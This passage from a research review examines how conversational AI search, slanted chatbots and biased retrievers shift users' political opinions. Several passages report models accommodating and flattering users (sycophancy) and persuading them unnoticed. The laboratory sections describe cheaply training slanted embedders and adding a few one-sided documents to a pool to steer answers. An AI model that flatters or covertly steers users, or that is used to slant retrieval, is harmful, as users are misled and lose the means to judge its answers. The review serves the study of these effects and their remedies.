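The dissonant system clearly did not reduce one-sided querying by close to the 27 points that the consonant system added, though a reduction of 10 points is still possible. Twenty minutes with the dissonant system also seems unlikely to have moved the average attitude by even a quarter of a point toward the other side. The result for agreement is much less certain, because the estimated effect is more than half the size of the consonant system's and the interval includes effects larger than that.

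### Why agreement might have the stronger effect

Sharma and colleagues propose several mechanisms for the one-sided querying but did not test any of them experimentally. The first is that conversational queries are longer and more expressive. One participant, for example, complained at length about greedy colleges before asking whether the cost of college was the real issue. This may explain the difference between web and conversational search, but not the difference between the consonant and neutral systems, since both groups used the same kind of interface.

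The second possible explanation is that people treat the exchange as social and speak more freely to a partner who agrees with them. This would produce the observed asymmetry, because disagreement doesn't give users the same encouragement.

The third, linguistic accommodation, is the tendency of speakers to adopt each other's way of talking. On its own, it fits the results less well, because if users were adopting the system's language, the dissonant system should have shifted their questions toward the opposing side, and it hardly did. Accommodation could still contribute if people imitate only partners they like or agree with.

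A more mundane possibility is that users were accepting offers from the system. In one of the paper's examples, a participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and then asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which looks like a reply to such an offer. If the consonant system kept offering more material on the user's side and users kept accepting, their questions would become more one-sided without any change in their motives. The dissonant system presumably offered material for the other side, and users may have declined it more often.

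Defensiveness is another possible explanation. Participants rated the dissonant system as biased against them but did not clearly distinguish the consonant system from the neutral one, so they had more reason to discount the answers that challenged them.

The authors also consider whether people paid more attention to answers that agreed with them. In the two neutral conversational groups of the first experiment, people spent on average 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading answers that did not. But they had also asked more questions for their own side, which probably produced more agreeing answers. They gave the agreeing answers both more thumbs-up (0.29 versus 0.21) and more thumbs-down (0.08 versus 0.04), as expected if there were simply more of them. Reading time per answer, adjusted for length, would be a better test.

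Some of these explanations would be fairly easy to tell apart. Comparing queries by their position in the session would show whether the groups started out alike and when they diverged. Researchers could also vary tone and content independently. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) did this for ranked-choice voting and found that slanted information strongly affected attitudes and that flattery had a smaller, separate effect.

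### How firm the results are

Compared with the neutral system, the consonant system had a statistically significant effect on only two of the six measures, querying and agreement. For the other four, the p-values were between 0.053 and 0.094. Sharma and colleagues call such results marginally significant and count them as partial support for their hypotheses. Their summary describes polarization as significantly higher "across all measures", which is a stronger claim than their tests justify.

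In *The Prevalence of Marginally Significant Results in Psychology Over Time*, Olsson-Collentine, van Assen and Hartgerink (2019) examined 42,504 p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 and found that almost 40% were described as marginally significant. They advise against this practice because p-values in this range are weak evidence. All six measures moved in the predicted direction under the consonant system, which gives the prediction some support. However, the same people supplied all six, and someone who agrees strongly with an article will usually trust it too, so the measures are not independent confirmations.

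The neutral group is a more serious problem. The paper describes random assignment to all three kinds of system, but the neutral participants came from the first experiment and the others joined later. Platform trials in medicine, which add new treatments as they go, face the same problem when they compare a new treatment with patients who joined before it was available. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* describes how such comparisons can produce biased estimates and false positives if conditions change over time. The later participants may have had more experience with chatbots, or Prolific may have supplied a somewhat different mix of people. The researchers adjusted for demographics and prior use of conversational AI, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

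Recruiting the neutral group separately does not affect the comparison between the consonant and dissonant systems, whose users joined in the same round. The 31-point difference in their querying is therefore the most secure result of the second experiment. The asymmetry is less secure because it depends on where the neutral group lies between the other two. If agreement and disagreement had equal and opposite effects on querying, the neutral score would be about 28% instead of 15.6%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large in a group of 75, so the two rounds of recruitment would have to differ substantially, which is possible. Running all three groups at the same time would settle whether the asymmetry is real.

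The paper also contains several numerical inconsistencies. For the essays, it reports an effect of 0.7 standard deviations between the consonant and neutral systems. The published averages and standard deviations give about half that:

(51.69 − 34.79) / √((43.00² + 48.76²) / 2) ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for consonant against dissonant gives 0.71, so the reported figure probably belongs to that pair. Quoting 0.7 as the effect of a consonant system relative to a neutral one would overstate the effect by a factor of about two.

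The p-values for trust are also odd. The consonant system differs more from the neutral system (0.40 points) than from the dissonant one (0.31), yet the smaller difference has the smaller p-value. Adjusting for age, experience and the other control variables could have caused this, or the authors may have swapped the two figures.

The introduction gives the number of participants in the second experiment as 213, but the methods section gives 223. The methods figure is almost certainly right, since the three groups add up to 223. The Star reports 272 participants for the whole project, which matches the 124 people who started the first experiment plus the 148 recruited for the second. After exclusions, the analyses covered 263 different people across the two experiments.

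The query count is more puzzling. The authors say they classified an additional 265 queries for the second experiment, but 148 people at three to four queries each would have typed about 560. The 75 people in the neutral group typed about 265, so the authors may have accidentally printed that group's total, though only the original data could confirm this. None of these mistakes overturns the main result, but the query count concerns the most important measure.

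The experiments covered a narrow situation. All three topics were US policy disputes, and everyone was searching to write an essay, which may itself encourage people to look for arguments on their own side. Sessions were short, and the researchers did not contact participants later to see whether any effect lasted. A longer session would not necessarily bring more balance. When Leung and Urminsky had people search Google about the health effects of caffeine, the final beliefs of people who made a second search were at least as closely tied to their original beliefs as those of people who searched once. The effect of a consonant system might build up over many sessions, but a 20-minute study cannot test this.

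The 2024 system sent the user's question more or less directly to the retriever, whereas current search agents usually rewrite it first. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* analyses conversations in which agents turned long prompts into short queries, almost always with fewer than 10 to 15 words. The agents also drew on earlier turns and adjusted later queries to what they had already found. Rewriting could remove the user's slant, for example by turning a complaint about greedy colleges into a neutral query about tuition costs. It could also carry the slant forward, because an agent that builds queries from earlier turns may keep searching along the lines of a one-sided question.

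## Other experiments with people: does the effect recur, and do users notice the bias?

None of the later experiments tested the 2024 study's largest effect, which was that users asked more one-sided questions when the system agreed with them. The later experiments measured opinions and decisions, and several found bigger changes in opinion than the 2024 study did, often from answers that contradicted what people believed.

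### Slanted answers for people who want information

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to learn about two political topics from a chatbot. The topics were obscure, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end) and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. The chatbot, GPT-3.5, either had hidden instructions to lean liberal or conservative or was assigned no leaning. Participants sent it about five messages on average, and four in five began by asking what the topic was. They rated each topic on a seven-point scale before and after talking to the chatbot.

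The chatbot could move people away from their own party's position. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger conservative shift compared with Democrats who used the neutral model (converted from the published coefficient). On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model roughly quadrupled those odds in both parties. The liberal model had no detectably different effect on the liberal topics than the neutral model did, probably because the neutral model also moved both parties in the liberal direction.

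In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

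A slanted summary can also change opinions when the opposing evidence is on the same page. Xu and colleagues found that one-sided health summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.4 points on a six-point scale, compared with the same search results without a summary. Summaries of the harms also moved people's intentions and policy views by about 0.2 standard deviations. Summaries of the benefits had no detectable effect on either, but the difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so extra reading time does not explain the effect.

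A summary of the harms moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more when it was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Summaries of the benefits had more influence on people who trusted AI and on people who said they knew little about the topic. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the page, which may have affected those ratings.

### Biased rankings and biased podcasts

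Wang and colleagues report that people who heard an AI-generated podcast before seeing a page of search results changed their attitudes more than people who saw the page first, but their statistical model does not support this. The coefficient they cite (−0.376, p = 0.034) describes a difference between the groups before anyone had heard the podcast or seen the page. The terms for the effect of order on later attitude change were not significant.

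Compared with neutral material, the biased podcast moved attitudes toward its side in all four comparisons, by 0.17 to 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, and two of these shifts were significant. The biased ranking moved attitudes toward its side in only one of four comparisons, and none of its effects was significant. This suggests that slanted generated text influences people more than a slanted order of results, but the evidence is tentative because each comparison involved only about 160 people and only two of the eight effects were significant. Over the whole session, 41% of participants kept the rating they started with and 25% became more committed to it.

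### Chatbots that argue a position

In Jiang and colleagues' debates, people's opinions seemed much more stable, while the model drifted toward the user. People who debated GPT-4o changed their rating by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, or 0.93 if the model had personal details about them. People in the control group, who read a single opposing statement and could search the web, changed theirs by 0.75. Neither difference from the control group was significant.

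This shows that a ten-minute debate added little to a written statement, not that opposing arguments have no effect, because the control group read one too. The averages also ignore direction, so a person who moved a point toward the model counts the same as one who moved a point away. In 22 of the 84 debates without personal details, the gap between participant and model closed mainly because the participant moved toward the model, and in 44 it closed mainly because the model moved.

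*The AI's Poker Face* used a control group that heard no arguments. Its 616 British participants either talked with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes or only recorded their own views. When GPT-4o argued that feminism has not gone far enough, participants' opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction on an 11-point scale, relative to the control group. When it argued that feminism has gone too far, opinions moved 0.38 points the other way. When it had no assigned position, opinions still moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

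The model also argued one position more skillfully than the other. It responded to the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough, but only 25% when it argued the opposite. The researchers suspect that the model picked up a leaning in training, but concede that there may simply be fewer good arguments for one side. Either way, two instructions that differ only in which side to argue can produce biases of quite different strength.

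The "not far enough" model had its largest effect on people who initially disagreed with it. In the 2024 results, by contrast, the agreeing system generally had the stronger effects. The difference is probably partly because people who already agree with the model have less room to move toward its view.

### Chatbots without an assigned position

Slanted models can push people apart, but ordinary ones might bring them together. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, without assigning them a side. The 4,088 American participants rated policy proposals before and after a conversation. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with a model, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel.

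The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens receives balanced reading material, discusses the proposals in small groups and questions competing experts. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as in the polls. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03).

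The spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points after the conversations, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the polls. The growth was not significantly larger than the control group's (p = 0.07), so the study found no depolarising effect but did not establish a polarising one. A likely reason for the difference from the polls is that people in a private chat don't have to listen to fellow citizens who disagree with them.

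### Why the results differ

The experiments used different rating scales. Dividing each shift by the length of its scale gives a rough comparison:

| Experiment | Participants | What leaned to one side | Comparison group | Shift toward the bias, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 | Summary on a balanced page | Same page without a summary | About 8% |
| *The AI's Poker Face* | 616 | Voice chatbot | People recording their own views | 10% or 4%, depending on the side |
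| Wang and colleagues | 483 | Order of results, and podcast | Balanced page and podcast | Podcast 3% to 11%; no detectable effect of the page |
| Fisher and colleagues | 299 | Chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Reported as odds only |
| Jiang and colleagues | 266 | Chatbot arguing against the user | One opposing statement | Direction not measured |
| Hewitt and colleagues | 4,088 | Nothing deliberately | Chat about travel | Does not apply |

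By the same calculation, the 2024 consonant system strengthened people's original attitudes by about 5%, and the dissonant system did not move people toward the other side.

Familiarity with the topic explains some of the difference. People who have just learned what covenant marriage is have no settled view on it, whereas the 2024 study deliberately chose disputes on which most people already had one. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since 46% of participants kept their rating on highly controversial topics such as abortion, compared with 38% on milder ones such as whether obesity is a disease. But familiarity does not explain all of the difference, because one of the largest shifts in the table was on feminism, a familiar topic.

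The studies also differ in whether people asked for information or expected an argument. Jiang and colleagues had participants write down their opinion and then defend it, which probably made them more reluctant to give way than someone asking a factual question. But the choice of control group may well have mattered more. Jiang and colleagues' control group read an opposing argument, while the feminism study's control group heard none, so the feminism study could show a larger difference between groups.

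All of these experiments measured opinions within a single session. Wang and Liu had 1,321 people do three searches in a row on topics such as school uniforms and found that most of the attitude change appeared right after the first search. This suggests the effect levels off quickly within a session, but it is weak evidence of what happens to someone who uses the same slanted system every week for a year.

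Behaviour is not consistently easier or harder to shift than stated attitudes. The mayors' budgets and the essays in the 2024 study both shifted readily, and in both cases people could put the system's answers straight into their work. By contrast, summaries of the benefits of raw milk and similar products changed people's opinions of those products but did not detectably change whether they intended to consume them.

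### Most of the experiments tested only the generator

In these experiments, participants' own questions never determined which documents they saw. Fisher, Hewitt and their colleagues used no document pool, and neither did the two studies of arguing chatbots. The other experiments showed everyone a fixed set of results. Wang and Liu's participants chose from 14 ready-made queries, but their choice did not affect the results.

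*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) tested real retrieval, but for live events instead of political opinions. People who searched by chat covered an average of 1.10 of three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre) per session, compared with 1.87 for those who used ordinary filters and 1.62 for those who had both. The platform had no user profiles and did not try to infer what people wanted. Chat searches were narrower because people asked for what they expected the catalogue to contain, and the retriever returned matching events. The same mechanism could operate with opinions, although missing an objection to one's views is different from missing an event.

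### What users notice and what they miss

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, tested directly whether people notice biased answers. They asked 27 crowd workers to rate ten answers each to broad or contested questions, such as whether algorithms are biased against people of colour. Each answer came in one of three versions, which covered several viewpoints equally, mentioned several but developed only one, or presented a single viewpoint. The workers rated the one-sided answers lower for diversity and balance, and the effect was small to medium.

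Another 96 workers rated answers that were either correct or contained errors, some with a source and some without. They largely missed the errors. The researchers report no significant effects, although their results include one for perceived correctness (p = 0.014), which falls below their threshold for a "small" effect. Missing and invalid sources did not reduce the workers' confidence in the answers.

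The workers' comments give some idea of the cues they used. In the study of viewpoints, 64 of 270 comments mentioned a lack of diversity, 25 mentioned bias and 22 mentioned imbalance. Workers who noticed bias were not always dissatisfied, since 11 of the 25 comments about it came with a high satisfaction rating. In the study of errors, about half of the 960 answers had no source, yet workers complained of this in only 21 comments. In 185 comments, they praised qualities such as fluency, detail and logic, which a false answer can have as easily as a true one.

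These results probably overstate how well people spot bias in normal use. The researchers asked the workers about balance, which prompted them to look for it, and deliberately made the flaws easy to detect. They also did not account for the workers' own opinions. This matters for systems biased toward the user's views, because participants in the 2024 study recognised bias against their views more readily than bias in their favour.

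Without such prompting during the conversation, 54% of the people who used one of Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots later identified it as biased. Their opinions and budgets moved about as much as those of people who had not noticed. The comparison is weak, because only about 100 people noticed and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, it gives no reason to think that recognising bias is enough to resist it.

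People also misjudge what happens during a conversation. Jiang and colleagues' participants noticed the model moving closer to them, but they estimated that the gap had closed by 29% of the rating scale, while the researchers measured 44%. In the feminism study, people found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although one version moved opinions more than twice as far as the other. Sycophancy, meaning flattery and the avoidance of real disagreement, was associated with higher ratings of persuasiveness but not with larger changes of opinion.

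### Getting people to consider the other side

Researchers have tested a few remedies on users. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) examined messages that people read before talking to ChatGPT.

One general message explained that no system can be perfectly neutral and advised treating the answers as helpful tools, not as the final truth. As the paper's title states, a model that people perceive as politically biased persuades them less. Such a warning may work better than users noticing the bias later because they see it before the arguments. But it could also make people dismiss accurate answers, and people who are harder to persuade don't necessarily consider the other side.

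Other tests changed what people saw. Wang and Liu describe an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which obscuring some search results reduced clicks on those that agreed with the user. It is unclear how to do this in conversational search, where one answer merges the sources. Instructing a chatbot to give several perspectives is easier, and in Leung and Urminsky's experiment it changed people's beliefs without making the answers seem less useful. Adding filters to the chat interface for live events restored about two-thirds of the lost breadth.

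Giving people the means to check an answer has worked less well. Participants in the 2024 study rarely opened the source links. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which studied 199 people with access to fact-checking tools, concludes from earlier research that people appear to keep over-relying on chatbots even when they can also search the web.

Several other remedies are only proposals. Fisher and colleagues recommend teaching people about AI because, in some comparisons, participants who said they knew more about it were less affected. The study did not test any teaching. Jiang and colleagues suggest warning users when a model moves too quickly toward their position. *The AI's Poker Face* proposes marking responses in which the model accommodates the user, and Łajewska and colleagues want systems to tell users about an answer's limits and possible inaccuracies.

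## Laboratory tests of the retriever's leaning

Most of the experiments with users varied the generator's instructions and did not change the retriever. Laboratory tests can instead keep the instructions fixed and change which documents the generator receives. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) trained 120 versions of a small embedder to lean by different amounts, paired 40 of them with six language models, and measured which side the answers favored. The answers' leaning shifted roughly in proportion to the retriever's, a lot in some models and hardly at all in others.

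### How a retriever can lean on a balanced pool

An embedding reflects a passage's viewpoint as well as its topic, so the viewpoint can affect the passage's measured similarity to a question. Suppose a pool holds one article for universal health care and one against, and the embedder scores their similarity to the question at 0.82 and 0.80. A system that fetches only one document will always fetch the article in favor. If one side has a similar small lead on most questions, the generator will receive mostly that side's articles, even though the pool is balanced.

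Real embedders also lean, but less than that. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues built a pool with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements and searched it with 200 questions, using GTE-base, the embedder that Kim and colleagues started from. By their bias score, the top statement was liberal for about 117 questions and conservative for about 83, a difference they do not explain.

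The user's wording can add a further lean. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested five newer embedders and the word-matching method BM25 on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and right on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each pair about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, one question asked whether a higher minimum wage would fairly reduce inequality, and the other asked whether it would unfairly destroy jobs. All six retrievers returned more articles from the question's side, and did so again on 2,552 real questions from Reddit.

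The effect was small. Between the top ten results for the two questions in a pair, about one article was replaced by one from the other side for every four to nine pairs. Partisan vocabulary explained little of this effect, so replacing loaded words with neutral ones might not remove it. However, both questions in a pair asked about the same aspect of the same story, while real users with different politics also ask about different things.

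### The 120 embedders

GTE-base has 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. To make it lean conservative, Kim and colleagues gave it training questions with documents from both sides and adjusted it to place conservative documents closer to the question and liberal ones further away. They varied how much of the embedder they adjusted, how long they trained it and how much of the original model they blended back in. This produced 60 versions for politics. Another 60 favoured documents about women over documents about men.

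For each subject, the researchers picked 20 versions spread evenly across the range. Combining these with six generators made 240 systems. Training each embedder took less than two hours on one graphics processor, and light training did little harm to accuracy, so an operator who wanted a slanted retriever could easily train one.

The political test had 200 questions, such as how gun control affects public safety, each with one liberal and one conservative answer. The system retrieved a single document from a collection of social media posts, news articles and congressional newsletters. It then prompted the generator to choose the better answer based on that document.

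Kim and colleagues used one measure of bias throughout:

bias = (conservative results − liberal results) / all results

The score runs from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative), and a text that leans both ways or neither way counts as zero. For example, if the top document were liberal for 120 questions, conservative for 34 and neither for 46, the embedder bias would be (34 − 120) / 200 = −0.43. These counts are invented, but the original GTE-base did score −0.43 in this test.

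The "embedder bias" score describes the retrieved documents, so it includes any leaning in the pool they came from. This may partly explain why GTE-base scored −0.43 here but only −0.17 on the balanced pool in *ReFaRAG*. The scores are also approximate, because a language model labelled the documents as left, right or centre, and it agreed with human judges only 60% of the time. The humans agreed with one another 64% of the time, so the labels are about as good as one could expect.

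### The relation, term by term

Kim and colleagues describe the whole system with one equation:

RAG bias = sensitivity × embedder bias + the model's own bias + noise

RAG bias is the bias of the generator's answers when it has a retrieved document. The model's own bias is the bias of its answers to the same questions without one. Noise covers other influences, such as a badly written or irrelevant document.

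Sensitivity is the share of the retriever's leaning that reaches the answers. Replacing ten liberal documents, out of 200, with conservative ones raises the embedder bias by 0.10. About ten answers also switch sides if the sensitivity is 1, about six if it is 0.6, and none if it is 0.

In one of the paper's examples, two models answered differently after being given the same passage. The question was what role government should play in the move to renewable energy. With the original embedder, the system retrieved a passage calling for government purchasing to support clean energy, and Llama 8B chose the liberal answer. With a retrained embedder, the system instead retrieved a Republican passage about free markets. Given that passage, Llama 8B switched to the conservative answer, but Gemma 9B chose the liberal one.

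### Estimating the sensitivity

The published figures give two points on each model's line. With the original embedder at −0.43, Llama 405B's answers scored −0.47. They would reach zero with an embedder at 0.04. The slope between the two points is the sensitivity:

(0 − (−0.47)) / (0.04 − (−0.43)) = 0.47 / 0.47 = 1.0

For Llama 8B, the bias of the answers rose from −0.50 to zero as the embedder bias rose from −0.43 to 0.40, a slope of 0.50 / 0.83 ≈ 0.6. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from the paper, and the last two are estimates calculated the same way.

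| Generator | Own bias, no document | Answers with original embedder | Embedder bias that balances the answers | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated answer bias if the embedder bias were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B** | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| **Llama 70B** | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| **Llama 405B** | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| **Mistral 7B** | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
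| **Gemma 9B** | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| **Gemma 27B** | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

These are rough estimates, each based on two points. One is the balancing point, which comes from a line that Kim and colleagues fitted through 20 embedders. The other is a single system, which may lie off that line. The paper presents the fitted lines as graphs, and its description of them matches the order in the table. Llama 405B is more sensitive than Llama 8B, and the Gemma models are the least sensitive. The figure for Gemma 27B is the least certain, since rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.07 to 0.12.

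The estimates also show a problem with the equation. If the embedder bias were zero and the noise averaged out, Llama 405B should answer at its own bias of −0.81. The estimate is −0.04, so the "noise" would have to be +0.77. It would also be large and positive for the other Llama models and Mistral, so it is a systematic effect rather than noise. The last two terms therefore act as a single constant that researchers have to measure with documents present.

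A small change to the equation fits better. Suppose the generator follows the document on a share *s* of the questions and its own leaning on the rest:

RAG bias = s × embedder bias + (1 − s) × the model's own bias

For an embedder bias of zero, this gives −0.34 for Llama 8B, −0.07 for Llama 70B, 0 for Llama 405B and −0.37 for Mistral, all within 0.1 of the estimates in the table. Kim and colleagues do not propose this version, and six models are too few to test it properly, but it makes sense of their results, since a model that always follows the document does not show its own leaning.

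### What follows for someone trying to steer or balance the answers

Answers can be biased even when the retriever is balanced. With a balanced retriever, Llama 8B and Mistral would still lean clearly liberal, and five of the six models needed a conservative-leaning embedder to bring the bias in their answers to zero. Testing the retriever alone therefore can't show an operator that the whole product is neutral.

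A small retriever can also influence the leaning of an answer more than a far larger generator does. Llama 405B has about 3,700 times as many parameters as GTE-base and had a strong liberal bias of its own, yet the leaning of its answers followed the retriever's almost exactly. The retriever's influence has little to do with its size, because it chooses what the generator reads and the generator is prompted to rely on that material. The larger Llama models were more sensitive to the retriever's bias than the smallest one. Kim and colleagues think this is because the larger models follow instructions better. If so, more capable generators could be easier to steer through their documents. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 27B appears less sensitive than Gemma 9B.

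Some models are so insensitive to the retriever's bias that no retriever can balance them. The embedder bias can't go beyond 1, so if a model answered at −0.5 with a balanced retriever and had a sensitivity of 0.3, even an entirely conservative set of documents would only bring it to −0.2. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen 2 7B was such a model, with a strong leaning of its own and low sensitivity. Low sensitivity would also protect users from an operator who slanted the retriever, but they would still get the model's own slant.

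Resistance also depends on the topic, so a model that passes a test on one topic may be easy to steer on another. In the gender test, the generators had to name a person who fitted a description, such as a famous athlete. The same two-point method gives sensitivities of about 0.8 to 1.1 for all six generators, including 0.83 for Gemma 27B, which hardly moved on politics. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers had trained these models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and jobs but not to balance the names of public figures.

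Kim and colleagues also tilted the retriever without retraining it, by multiplying the part of each question's embedding that pointed in the direction of the word "republican" by up to three before searching. The answers' leaning again changed linearly with the documents' leaning, but this method reduced retrieval quality more than retraining did. Picking at random among the top three or top eight documents, which was meant as a remedy, changed almost nothing because most of those documents leaned the same way.

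### Changing the mix of documents

In a further test, Kim and colleagues changed the document pool instead of the embedder. They collected the 100 documents closest to each political question and kept 1,282 liberal and 1,282 conservative ones. They then varied the ratio of liberal to conservative documents and ran Llama 405B with three embedders: the original, one that gave balanced answers on the balanced pool, and one trained much more heavily in the conservative direction.

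With the first two embedders, the answers' leaning changed linearly with the mix of documents. The embedder that balanced the answers on the even pool also kept them nearly balanced after small changes in the mix. An operator could therefore add a few documents without readjusting the retriever.

With the heavily trained embedder, the relationship was no longer linear. The paper does not establish why. One plausible reason is that such an embedder keeps finding documents from its favoured side even when the pool contains very few, so changing the mix makes little difference over much of the range. Another is that heavy training made the embedder worse at finding relevant documents, and the generator followed its own leaning when the document did not help. The test on gender, with a pool of 352 documents, showed the same pattern.

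The straight-line relation therefore works well for moderate biases but poorly for extreme ones. This matters for comparisons with the 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which removed all of one side's documents.

### Other retrievers and several documents

Kim and colleagues found similar linear relationships when they repeated the main test with a second embedder, E5-base-v2, and with different pools. These checks have the same weakness as the original test, because retraining an embedder may change how relevant the retrieved documents are as well as their political leaning.

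*ReFaRAG* avoids this. Zhao and colleagues split the pool into a liberal and a conservative half, found the best match in each, and gave the generator one of the two, chosen by a weighted random draw. If the chance of the liberal document is *p*, the expected bias of the documents is 1 − 2p, so a chance of 70% gives −0.4. The embedder never changes, yet the bias of the answers still rose linearly with the bias of the documents for all four generators they tested. This is good evidence that the leaning of the documents caused the shift.

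A score near zero in these tests may not mean that a model is neutral, because refusals count as zero. Without a document, Gemma 9B scored only −0.145, but it refused 85.5% of the 200 questions, and the score implies that all 29 of its answers were liberal. With a document, Gemma's refusal rate fell to 8%, and Mistral's fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Retrieval can therefore reveal a leaning that refusals would otherwise hide.

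Products usually pass on several documents, not one. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the relation to two, three and five, with a separate weight for each position in the prompt:

RAG bias = w₁ × bias at position 1 + … + wₖ × bias at position k + constant

If the weights for five documents were 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, a conservative document followed by four liberal ones would contribute 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05 in total, so the first document would almost cancel the other four. The real weights differed between models. On political questions, Llama 8B and Gemma 9B relied most on the early documents, Mistral on both the early and the late ones, and Qwen 2.5 7B on all of them fairly evenly. Each document mattered less as the number of documents grew.

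To test the equation, the researchers fitted it to some mixtures of documents and used it to predict the answers for others. On politics, it explained 90% to 99% of the variation, with an average error of 0.03 to 0.08. It did worse on gender with more documents, and explained only 40% for Gemma with five, possibly because that model refused so many questions. Some of the weights in that case were negative, so a document about a woman in that position made the answers slightly more male. By the researchers' count, the equation successfully predicted the answers for unseen mixtures in 17 of 24 combinations of model, subject and number of documents.

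They also used the equation to choose documents that should bring the political answers within 0.1 of zero. The answers met that target in 8 of 12 cases, and three of the four misses involved Gemma. The equation did fairly well on this test, which is harder than fitting a line to existing results.

Adding documents did not by itself balance the answers. The document pool was balanced and GTE-base leaned only slightly liberal (−0.12), but Llama's answers scored −0.30 with one document and −0.25 with five. Qwen's scored −0.32 with one and −0.42 with five.

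### How far the results carry over

The political tests forced the generator to choose one of two answers. A written answer can present both sides, so a liberal document might change its emphasis without changing its conclusion, and these scores would not capture that. The prompts also told the generator to rely on the document, and Kim and colleagues note that a different prompt could change the sensitivity. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues combined a slanted retriever with an instruction to take sides, so the tests cannot show how those two biases interact.

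All the generators date from 2024. The 2026 study added documents but not newer models, and Tang and colleagues tested newer embedders without a generator. Current models could be more sensitive if they follow instructions more closely, but they might also be better at recognising a one-sided document, which would make them less sensitive.

A user's own wording seems to have only a small effect, though this is a rough estimate. Tang and colleagues tested how much of the gap between left- and right-leaning questions came from vocabulary, and the largest gap they started from was 0.062, for an OpenAI embedder on the Reddit questions. Even with a sensitivity of 1, a gap of that size would switch only about three answers in a hundred. Kim and colleagues moved some models from a clear liberal leaning to balance by changing only the embedder, so a deliberate slant in the retriever can have a much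 larger effect than the one users introduce by accident.

None of these tests involved users. A change of 0.1 in the bias score means about one answer in twenty switched sides, but the score doesn't measure how many readers would notice or change their minds.

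## Laboratory tests of one-sided document pools, and of balancing them

The generator can receive a one-sided set of documents because the retriever is slanted or because the document pool is, and people with no access to the retriever can slant the pool. Yang and colleagues added a few true documents to one side of a roughly balanced pool, then tested whether an operator could undo the effect. The answers moved toward that side even when only two documents were added per topic.

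### Adding true documents to one side

The test had 210 questions, five on each of 42 controversial topics such as selling birth control without a prescription. The pool held about 52,000 documents, most of them unrelated to these topics. The rest included 738 supporting and 740 opposing arguments from ProCon.org, and 420 neutral documents from Wikipedia.

The researchers then added short documents written by a language model, putting only supporting documents in one version of the pool and only opposing ones in another. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and concluded that the source passages backed every verifiable claim and that every document clearly took the intended side.

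For each question, the retriever passed its top five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which had to answer from them in three to five sentences. GPT-5 mini then labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels, excluding refusals and blocked answers. In a check of 50 answers, 45 labels matched the human-reviewed ones.

The table gives the stance scores, with 95% intervals in brackets:

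| Documents added per topic | Share of the topic's debate documents | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6.4% | +0.115 (+0.014 to +0.215) | −0.129 (−0.234 to −0.019) |
| **4** | 11.9% | +0.230 (+0.124 to +0.335) | −0.197 (−0.301 to −0.086) |
| **5** | 14.4% | +0.297 (+0.187 to +0.409) | −0.234 (−0.343 to −0.119) |
| **7** | 18.9% | +0.373 (+0.260 to +0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) |

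A score of +0.373 means supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 78 out of 209. With no documents added, the margin was nine out of 210. Each percentage point of added documents moved the score by roughly 0.02, which fits the linear relation from the retriever tests.

The share counts only a topic's ProCon documents and the additions. It leaves out the neutral documents and the rest of the pool. For example, adding seven documents to a topic that already has 30 gives a share of

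7 / (30 + 7) ≈ 18.9%

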